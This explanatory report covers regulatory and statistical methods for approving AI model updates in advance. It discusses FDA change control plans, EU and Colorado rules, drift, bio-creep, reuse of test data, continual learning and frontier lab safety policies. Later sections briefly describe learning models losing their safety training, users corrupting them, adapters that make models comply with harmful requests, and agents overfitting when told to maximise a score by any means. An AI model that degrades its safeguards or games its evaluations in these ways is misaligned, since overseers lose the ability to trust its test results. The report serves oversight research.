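Reviewers can approve a change plan in advance instead of reviewing each new version of a model. The plan lists the changes a team may make, how the team must test each one, and what limits the new version must meet. Updates that stay within the plan need no new approval.

The fullest example is the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with a medical device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

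### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

Manufacturers generally need a new application when they change a device significantly after authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every retraining. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law for all kinds of devices in December 2022, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

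The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) explains how to write such a plan for an AI device. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 under the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the reissued version, which has the same three-part plan and six example devices. The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

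A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. For smaller changes, the manufacturer generally just keeps a record. So a retraining qualifies for a plan because the FDA has already examined how the manufacturer will carry it out, not because the change is minor.

### The three parts of a plan

The table shows the FDA's three parts, with an example of what the lender could write for its monthly refit.

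| Part | What it contains | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, with how and how often they will happen | Refit monthly on newer loans, keeping the same features, label definition and hyperparameters |
| Modification protocol | The methods for developing, testing and releasing each change | Release a refit only if it changes less than 3% of decisions and no age group's approval rate falls by more than 2 points |
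| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | More current estimates, but a risk of refusing more young applicants |

The FDA recommends listing only a few modifications, each specific enough to test. Suitable ones include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a patient group underrepresented in the original data. "Improve the model over time" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what test it should pass.

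The modification protocol has four components:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a run.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks for each change.
- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will release the new version, tell users about it, monitor it and, where applicable, roll it back.

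The manufacturer has to compare the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, since a small loss at each update could otherwise go unnoticed. It also has to test performance that it did not intend to change. These requirements are stricter than an automated gate that compares a candidate only with the current version on overall accuracy.

If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it has to record the result and leave the old version in place. But it may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. *Small Change*, a law firm's commentary (Baumhardt, 2025), notes that the final guidance clarified this rule. A second test is reasonable if, say, a server crashed during the first. However, the manufacturer judges why its own test failed, and each repeat gives an inadequate model another chance to pass.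 If such a model has a 5% chance of passing on each fresh set of test data, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

The impact assessment compares the original device with versions that each include one planned change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its model and to support a new scanner. Each change could be safe alone, but the retrained model might do badly on the new scanner's images.

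### Automatic updates

The FDA calls an update automatic if software implements it, and manual if any step needs a person's input, review or decision. Under this definition, the lender's refit is manual if someone has to approve promotion, even if software does everything else.

Plans can cover both kinds. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates but that they add complexity. It suggests setting boundaries on what the software may change, but doesn't say how tight they should be. The lender, for example, could limit how far any applicant's score may move in one refit. FDA staff particularly recommended discussing automatic updates with the agency before applying.

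The plan must also state whether every device will get the same update or updates will differ by site. Local updates can suit a hospital's own patients better, but they create more versions to monitor. If 200 hospitals each retrain a model every quarter, the manufacturer will have 800 new versions a year. A fault at one hospital may affect too few patients to show up in the overall figures.

### What falls outside a plan

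A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its "indications for use", which cover the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. In the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones if their cameras met the plan's minimum specifications. The manufacturer would need a new application to use heat-sensing cameras, which the plan didn't mention, or to offer the software directly to patients.

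A new version can need an application even if it performs well. In another example, software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function needs an application, even though the software is just as accurate at the new task and the manufacturer trained it on the same images.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if it departs from the plan's protocol. In one example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer will need to submit a new application. The lender would be in the same position if its plan defined a good loan by twelve months of payments and a retraining used six.

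If a manufacturer departs from an authorized plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

A further safeguard applies to devices that reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. It can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. This stops manufacturers from justifying new devices by comparing them with versions the FDA never examined.

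### A retraining the plan allows, and one it doesn't

The FDA's first example is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must not fall more than a set margin below the original's.

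The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on the same 2,000 episodes. The original detects 1,800 and the retrained version 1,790, a loss of 0.5 percentage points. The original detects 60 episodes that the retrained version misses, and the retrained version detects 50 that the original misses.

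The manufacturer also has to allow for chance. If b and c are the numbers of episodes that only the old and only the new version detect, and n is the number of episodes, the standard error of the change in sensitivity is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which here is about 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the labelling, tell users and release it without asking the FDA.

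With only 400 test episodes and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.8, and the version would fail. So a pass mark is of little use without a rule for the size of the test set. Both results would have passed under a plan that only required the average loss to be below 2 points.

In the retraining that the plan doesn't allow, the manufacturer again adds data. The new version has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The FDA would require a new application because the plan had no methods for testing such predictions, and because doctors might respond differently to an early warning than to an alarm about instability that has already begun.

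A limit on changes in sensitivity would not have caught this, because sensitivity did not change. The manufacturer has to notice that it is proposing a new use.

### Few devices have plans

The FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan.

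*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were complete, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 together. That is possible, but the studies may have selected devices or identified plans differently. In both studies, most new AI devices had no plan.

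Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some manufacturers may rarely retrain their models. Others may find it hard to commit to methods and pass marks years ahead, since any departure would require a new application. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The researchers also checked what the public can learn about each plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The study also looked for a plan for notifying users, and about 12 of the 43 lacked at least one of these four elements. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found a persistent lack of the technical detail needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed.

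The FDA may have approved complete plans despite these gaps in the public documents, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of public summaries. But a hospital may be unable to tell what scores a retrained model had to reach, or whether anyone checked it on patients like the hospital's.

Some manufacturers do describe their updates in detail. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* covers how Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was retrained under an authorized plan. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the protocol called for a check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in any subgroup.

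### Is a locked model safer than an adaptive one?

Regulators often distinguish "locked" algorithms, which don't change after release, from "adaptive" ones, which learn from new data. In 2024, when the FDA published its final guidance on plans for preapproved changes, the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked and the plans as the solution.

Boris Babic and colleagues objected to this emphasis in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), published in response to the FDA's discussion paper. They argued that a locked algorithm can also become unsafe, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. An algorithm may also treat two very similar patients differently, whether or not it is still learning. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on planning for future changes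 to the algorithm.

The objection is right about drift, which a regulator would miss if it treated locking as a guarantee of safety. The two classes are also hard to separate, since the lender's model is locked for a month at a time but adaptive over a year. In later guidance, the FDA treats the distinction as a range, from "primarily locked" devices, which change once a year or less, to devices that adapt continuously. It also asks manufacturers for monitoring plans. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring for drift in AI devices more broadly. These steps provide part of what Babic and colleagues wanted.

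Frequent updates still warrant different treatment. A changing world doesn't alter which model the test results describe, but a refit does, because the results are then evidence about the previous version. The lender also needs to know which version refused an applicant to investigate a complaint, and that gets harder as versions multiply. Monitoring can't replace a test before release when outcomes take a year to arrive, as they do for loans. A model that keeps learning therefore needs limits on how it may change, in addition to the monitoring that every model needs.

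### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as the lender's scoring model. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market or into use. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention retraining or how many parameters change, so a new cut-off could qualify and a complete refit might not.

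Article 43(4) adds an explicit exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This closely resembles an FDA plan. The lender could describe its monthly refit, the tests and the range of acceptable results, and a refit with results in that range wouldn't need a new assessment.

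The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan and can refuse it. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A lender that builds its own model could therefore write its own plan, approve it and exempt its own refits. Supervisors can examine the documents later, but whether the exemption is sound depends on the lender's internal review.

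It is also unclear how precise the description must be. A statement such as "the model's parameters will change as new data arrive" would cover any refit, so it would set no limit on retraining. The exemption also refers to changes in performance, which suggests that the provider should state the range of performance it expects. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification, and this is one of the points where providers most need guidance.

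Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The lender has a clear feedback loop because it learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans. If the June model wrongly refuses most applicants under 25, next year's training data will contain few young borrowers, leaving little evidence for correcting the mistake in later models.

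Each refit in this loop could pass its tests, since the test data would leave out the same people. To fix this, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would get data that its own refusals hadn't filtered. A good plan would include such a sample from the start, because the lender can't collect the missing repayment records afterwards.

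The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A lender should confirm the dates in force before planning around them. (General-purpose models, such as the one that drafts the lender's letters, come under separate rules.)

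### Colorado's version

Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination, SB 24-205, borrowed the EU's idea but applied it to a different harm, algorithmic discrimination. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination. It exempted changes that result from a system's continued learning if the company using the system, or its contractor, had determined them in advance in an initial impact assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

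This test would suit the lender better than a financial threshold, which can miss a change that harms mainly one age group. Companies also had to repeat the impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, so even exempt refits would eventually have been examined.

The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to reconsider it. The 2024 wording may no longer apply, so a lender would need to check the current statute before relying on the exemption.

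### What a plan can and can't foresee

Pre-approval works best when a team refits a model often, using the same method for the same purpose, and can measure the results soon afterwards. It can also cost much less than separate reviews. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewing each of the twelve monthly refits costs the lender $108,000 a year, including the cost of delay, and prevents an expected $120,000 in losses, for a net gain of $12,000.

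Suppose that reviewing a plan costs $40,000 a year and lets refits go live without delay. This is better than separate reviews if it prevents at least 43% of the same $120,000 in losses, or about $52,000. It's uncertain whether it would, because a reviewer can find a missing test or a badly chosen limit in a plan, but not a fault in data that don't exist yet.

Some events can also make the plan's tests misleading. Suppose the government lets borrowers pause payments during a recession, and the lender's software records a paused loan as paid on time. A year later, the refitted model rates struggling borrowers as safe. The test data contain the same error, so the new version passes, and the lender has followed its plan exactly. Someone who knew about the payment pause could have stopped the refit, but nothing in the plan prompted anyone to check.

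The lender can reduce this risk by giving the plan an end date and listing events that suspend it, such as a new law, a change of data supplier or an unusual rise in complaints. Each refit would then need review until someone had checked that the plan's assumptions still held. The list will be incomplete, so people outside the team that builds the model also need the power to suspend the plan for other reasons.

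A plan is harder to write for a language model. A team can specify the change precisely, down to the dataset and the training method, and still not know which behaviours to test. For example, a plan written before researchers discovered the side effects of training on insecure code would probably have included no test for them.

Regulators are still working on this problem. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) sought views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before their release and monitor them afterwards. Pre-approved plans are also spreading beyond the United States. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how other agencies can adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

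## Can many small updates add up to an unreviewed change?

Suppose the lender's plan lets software promote each monthly refit if it is at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the version in use. If every refit loses the full 0.5 points, a model that was 90% accurate in January is 84% accurate a year later. At 100,000 applications a month, that means 6,000 more wrong decisions each month, although every update met its limit.

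The same arithmetic applies to measures the lender can check straight away. A plan that lets an age group's approval rate fall by 2 percentage points at each monthly refit allows a fall of 24 points in a year.

The lender can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the reference version, the last one that passed governance review. With a limit of 0.5 points, the twelfth refit then has to be at least 89.5% accurate, just like the first. (Financial supervisors tackle the same problem by asking firms to add up their small changes.)

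When each version is compared only with an earlier one, the latest can end up very different from the first. *Left to Their Own Devices*, an article on the FDA's 510(k) process, describes "predicate creep", in which each new device only has to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. In 1995 the FDA cleared a kit that tests for illicit drugs. In 2005 it cleared software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders as equivalent to that kit, and in 2008 it cleared a test for identifying a tumour's origin as equivalent to that software. Their common feature was a computer program that compared samples.

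### Keeping the reference version useful

The lender should score the candidate and the reference version on the same recent applicants. But the reference version goes stale too. If drift has reduced its accuracy from 90% to 84%, a candidate that is 83.5% accurate will pass. So the plan also needs a minimum accuracy that doesn't depend on any earlier version.

Comparing a candidate with an older version also takes more test cases. The standard error of a measured difference in accuracy is roughly √(churn / n), where n is the number of cases. With 3% churn and 10,000 cases, the one-sided 95% margin of error is about 0.3 points. After a year of refits, churn against the reference version might be 12%, which would double the margin to about 0.6 points. A candidate as accurate as the reference version would then fail more often than not, because the test couldn't rule out a loss of 0.5 points.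 The lender would need 40,000 cases to get the margin back to 0.3 points.

China's medical device regulator also compares retrained models with a fixed version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change if the model's performance shows a statistically significant difference from the last registered version's. The rule has no stated minimum difference, so whether a change counts as major depends heavily on the size of the test set.

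Eventually the lender will review a newer version and make it the reference. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, treats this as a change that needs its own "bridge test" against the old reference version. If each replacement may lose up to ρ and the current version may be up to ε worse than the current reference, then after K replacements

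total loss ≤ ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K

If ε and every ρ are 0.5 points, three yearly replacements allow a total loss of 2 points. Monthly comparisons with the previous version would allow 18 points over the same three years. The bound holds only if the measure and the population stay the same and no test result was wrong by chance.

### Chance errors add up too

A test uses a sample, so it will sometimes pass a version it should reject. If the chance of this is η for each bad candidate and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of G bad candidates passes is

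1 − (1 − η)^G

as Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) note in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. With η at 5%, this is 46% for twelve bad monthly candidates and 93% for 52 bad weekly ones.

These figures are for the worst case, in which every candidate is bad. If only one in 50 weekly candidates is bad, the chance that a bad version goes live during the year is about 5%. But the lender doesn't know how many of its candidates are bad, so it may want a guarantee that holds for any number of bad candidates.

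One way to get this is to set a total error rate and give each successive candidate a smaller share of it. Sun, Zeng and Wang make the rth candidate's share proportional to 1/r², so the shares add up to a fixed total even if the updates never stop. With a total of 5%, the first candidate gets an error rate of 3%, the twelfth 0.02% and the 52nd about 0.001%. The stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Under a standard bound that Lonkar also uses, the 52nd test needs about three times as many cases as the first.

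Sun, Zeng and Wang tried this on two AI agents that analyse data. One decides whether a drug is equivalent to an existing product, and it should wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. A language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. When the researchers deployed any update that seemed better than the current version at recognising equivalent drugs, every run at some point used a version that broke the 5% limit. When they applied the error budget and a fixed reference analysis, no run used a version that broke the limit. The final versions still had 82% of the statistical power reached by an idealised policy that could measure each version's error rate directly.

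The guarantee covers the simulated situations in which the researchers tested each version. They could generate new test data whenever they needed it because they knew what a non-equivalent drug looks like in the data. A lender would find it much harder to simulate applicants with known outcomes.

An error budget also can't correct a biased test. In a simulation by Lonkar, the automated grader overrated new versions so much that a version 10 points worse than the current one looked 15 points better. At least one harmful version passed in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of updates, and raising the number of test cases from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference. Checking the grader against a trusted method for each candidate reduced the failures to zero. This risk matters if the lender uses one language model to grade letters that another wrote.

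### Bio-creep

In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each company compares its drug with the latest one to pass, quality can decline with each new drug. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether it would also happen with medical algorithms.

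In the paper's set-up, a manufacturer proposes a new model at each time step, and software uses patient data collected afterwards to decide whether to approve it. The manufacturer may propose anything, including worse models, and may react to earlier decisions. A new model is an acceptable replacement for an old one if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than 5 points lower, and at least one of them is higher.

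The researchers compared six approval policies. In one simulation, the manufacturer tried to cause bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped with each proposal. Any single proposal could be approved, but two in a row lowered both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved model (specificity was nearly identical).

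| Approval policy | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, limiting the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with more leeway after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

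Comparing proposals only with the current version allowed bio-creep, while comparing them only with the original prevented it but let the model lose most of its later gains. Only the last two policies did well in both simulations. They require a proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, so the permitted loss is measured from the best of them.

The FDA recommends comparisons with the original device and the latest version, which are weaker than this. Suppose the lender's refits raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, and the next six each lose 0.5 points. All six would pass both comparisons, even though together they erase the whole improvement. The lender can detect this loss by also comparing candidates with the best version it has approved.

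The stricter policies count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable as a replacement for any earlier approved model. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of about 15 steps. The other divides that number by a count of proven improvements, so a manufacturer with a good record can have more proposals tested.

The strict tests that provide this protection also delay good updates, and they hold back many when most updates are improvements. When the simulated manufacturer retrained on a growing dataset, the policy that limits bad approvals ended with a model about as good as the others. But its average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% for approving everything and 57.4% for never updating.

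These results mostly assume that the patient population stays constant and that outcomes arrive promptly. In a further simulation, proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times. There, the policy that limits bad approvals averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for a model that never changed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no automated policy in their study could control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automated approvals in between.

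*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses changing populations. The software uses recent results to learn how readily to approve updates, and it can decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes only gradually, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin. At the example lender, declining could mean passing the application to a loan officer. The method still needs true outcomes at every step, and the lender waits a year for them.

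A narrower approach is to let software make only small changes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures, developed by the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA, that continually recalibrate or revise a model. Both guarantee that the updated model is worse than the original by no more than a certain margin. In a study of lung disease risk, the updated models outperformed the unchanged one.

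### Reusing the same test data

Labelled test cases are expensive, so teams often reuse them across many updates. A team that sees the results each time can gradually fit the model to those particular cases.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who does this deliberately. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. After each test, the developer learned only whether the change had passed. With an uncorrected 10% error rate per test, the procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

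Corrected procedures kept the chance of any bad approval at 10%. They account for every sequence of passes and failures that could occur, because each might lead the developer to propose a different model. With 50 yes-or-no results, there are 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible tests, and the 10% has to cover them all. Dividing it equally among the tests makes approval very hard. In a second simulation, where most updates were improvements, this method approved two updates on average.

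Feng and colleagues raised this to 5.5 by having the developer specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance. The closer the real updates stayed to that series, the less correction they needed. This is a statistical reason to have a pre-approved change plan, in addition to the administrative ones.

Software that proposes its own updates can misuse test data in the same way. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Under some existing methods for deciding which changes to accept, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A method that corrected for the number of candidates, rounds and possible histories reduced this to zero, with final performance within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

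Reusing test data often does less damage than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that machine-learning benchmarks have often stayed informative after years of heavy use. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, summarised each agent's strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and gave a new agent only that prompt and the training data. The new agents mostly matched the original performance, so the strategies couldn't have depended on many details of the test cases. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10% better on those data than on unseen data.

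The lender's risk therefore depends on how it makes updates. The risk is low for the monthly refit, because nobody designs it in response to test results and new repayment records arrive every month. The risk is higher for the language model that writes refusal letters, if the team keeps rewriting the prompt until it passes the same 200 test cases. An easy precaution is to tell the team only whether each version passed. Bertran and colleagues found that agents given only yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

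### When decisions shape the next training data

Fresh test data don't help with the lender's feedback loop, in which refused applicants leave no repayment records. If the model overestimates how likely self-employed applicants are to repay, some of them default and later refits lower the estimate. But if it underestimates that likelihood and the lender refuses them all, no new records show the mistake.

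Chance errors can therefore become permanent. If a small group of applicants has a true chance of repaying just above the cut-off, and each monthly refit has a 5% chance of wrongly putting the group below it, the lender has a 46% chance of refusing the group at least once within a year. After a refusal, the lender starts to lose the repayment data that could reverse the decision. Older loans would still provide some for a while, and a model that learns from similar applicants might recover. Over many refits, the lender could stop serving one small group after another without any change in who would repay.

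Accuracy tests would miss this, but the lender could detect it by scoring every applicant with both the new version and the reference version and comparing approval rates. The comparison also shows where trial loans to refused applicants would be most informative. If the reference version would approve 800 applicants whom the new version refuses, lending to a random sample of them will show which version is right.

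Medical models can have similar loops. Feng and colleagues note that the true diagnosis may be impossible to establish if a test's result changes what doctors and patients do next. If doctors treat everyone whom a model flags as high-risk and the treatment works, those patients will look low-risk in the next training set.

### Models that learn in use

The extreme case is a model that updates itself continuously, with no separate versions to approve. Today's language models mostly don't do this. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning new tasks makes a model worse at old ones. They warn that a model that learned during use could accidentally lose its safety training, and that malicious users could corrupt it with bad data. Cursor's loop for retraining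 its coding model on users' responses is a step toward continuous updating.

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described how this could go wrong without an attack. A coding assistant refuses a risky request, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less. After six months, its original test results no longer reflect how it behaves.

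The essay proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. It also suggests logging what the model learns, keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and replacing one-time approval with continuous certification. The essay acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. Testing more often may also teach the model how to pass the tests.

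In May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argued in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testing single versions of a system isn't enough. They distinguish learning within a conversation, through stored memory and through changes to the weights. The first two are already common, so a system's behaviour can drift even while its weights stay fixed. Two copies of the same system can also develop differently because they interact with different users, and nobody can fully test every copy after every change.

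One proposal is to run copies of a system through long series of interactions before release, using scripted inputs, simulated users or tasks the system chooses itself. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals and test what each copy can do and tends to do. The results would show what the system could become, and would help train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy will change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues see two main obstacles. Tiny differences between copies might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting, or every test copy might settle into good behaviour while a rare series of inputs would lead to bad behaviour. A single example can prove that either problem exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. They therefore suggest designing systems to learn more predictably, or to pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer track it. The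 paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test the method.

The team could already run a simple form of this test on the lender's model by taking five years of past data, running the monthly refit 60 times in sequence, and recording how far each version moves from the first. If some runs with different random seeds end up refusing twice as many young applicants, the refitting process needs work before anyone approves it. The replay can't fully reproduce the feedback loop, because past data lack outcomes for people earlier models refused.

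### How far has the model moved?

A drift limit needs a measure of how much the model has changed, and the simplest is the change in its weights. This takes little computation and no test data, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing any predictions, but a small adapter can make a language model comply with harmful requests. The measure also leaves out changes to stored memory, prompts or cut-offs.

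Churn against the reference version is closer to what matters. The lender has to measure it directly because it can't be calculated from the monthly figures. Twelve refits that each change 2% of decisions could leave anywhere from 0% to 24% of decisions different from the reference version's, depending on how many change back. Churn can still miss behaviour that is rare in the test cases, and it stays at zero if conditions change but the model doesn't.

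Results by group, such as approval and default rates for applicants under 25, show which groups gain or lose. But if a refit refuses 500 young applicants whom the previous model would have approved, and approves 500 other young applicants whom it would have refused, the group's approval rate stays the same. The lender may also not have thought to define the group that an update harms.

For language models, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking a profile of capabilities and tendencies, such as honesty and refusal patterns. They accept that no profile can fully predict behaviour. A system that has memorised a customer's billing record, or gained access to a new tool, may be able to do new kinds of harm even if its profile hasn't changed.

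The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that developers will eventually be able to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, to catch damage before it shows in the outputs. The tools for this don't exist yet, and choosing what to monitor will be difficult. A monitor that tracked only the signal Cao and colleagues measured at the end of each request would have detected no drift, even in the models with weakened refusals.

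A distance measured at one moment can also miss earlier changes that have since been reversed. If the June refit causes the lender to wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants and the July refit corrects the error, a check in December will not detect it. The lender needs to record the distance for every version it uses, including those it has already replaced.

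## When do AI labs review an updated model again?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have to decide when an updated model is different enough to need new safety tests. Many set out their answer in a frontier safety policy, which covers risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Early versions of the policies used numerical triggers, but the current ones at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on the company's own judgement of whether a model has become more capable.

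### The early numerical triggers

Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both makes a fourfold increase. Post-training is everything after a model's first large training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

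The six-month limit meant that a long series of small updates would eventually trigger an assessment, even if no single update was large enough to trigger one.

These intervals made sense only if the tests gave enough warning. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should fail a test while it was still a sixfold increase away from a dangerous level. With tests after every fourfold increase, a model that passed one round should still have been safe at the next. But Anthropic found that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods, and dropped the figure in 2024.

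Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a shorter time limit of three months, which the company once missed by three days. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the extra days allowed for better tests and that it extended the limit to avoid rushed work. The case shows an advantage of numerical triggers: anyone with the dates can check whether a company was late, whereas nobody can make the same check on a rule that applies to "significantly more capable" models.

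A numerical threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching a fourfold increase.

### What the current policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets no amount of compute that triggers a new review. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

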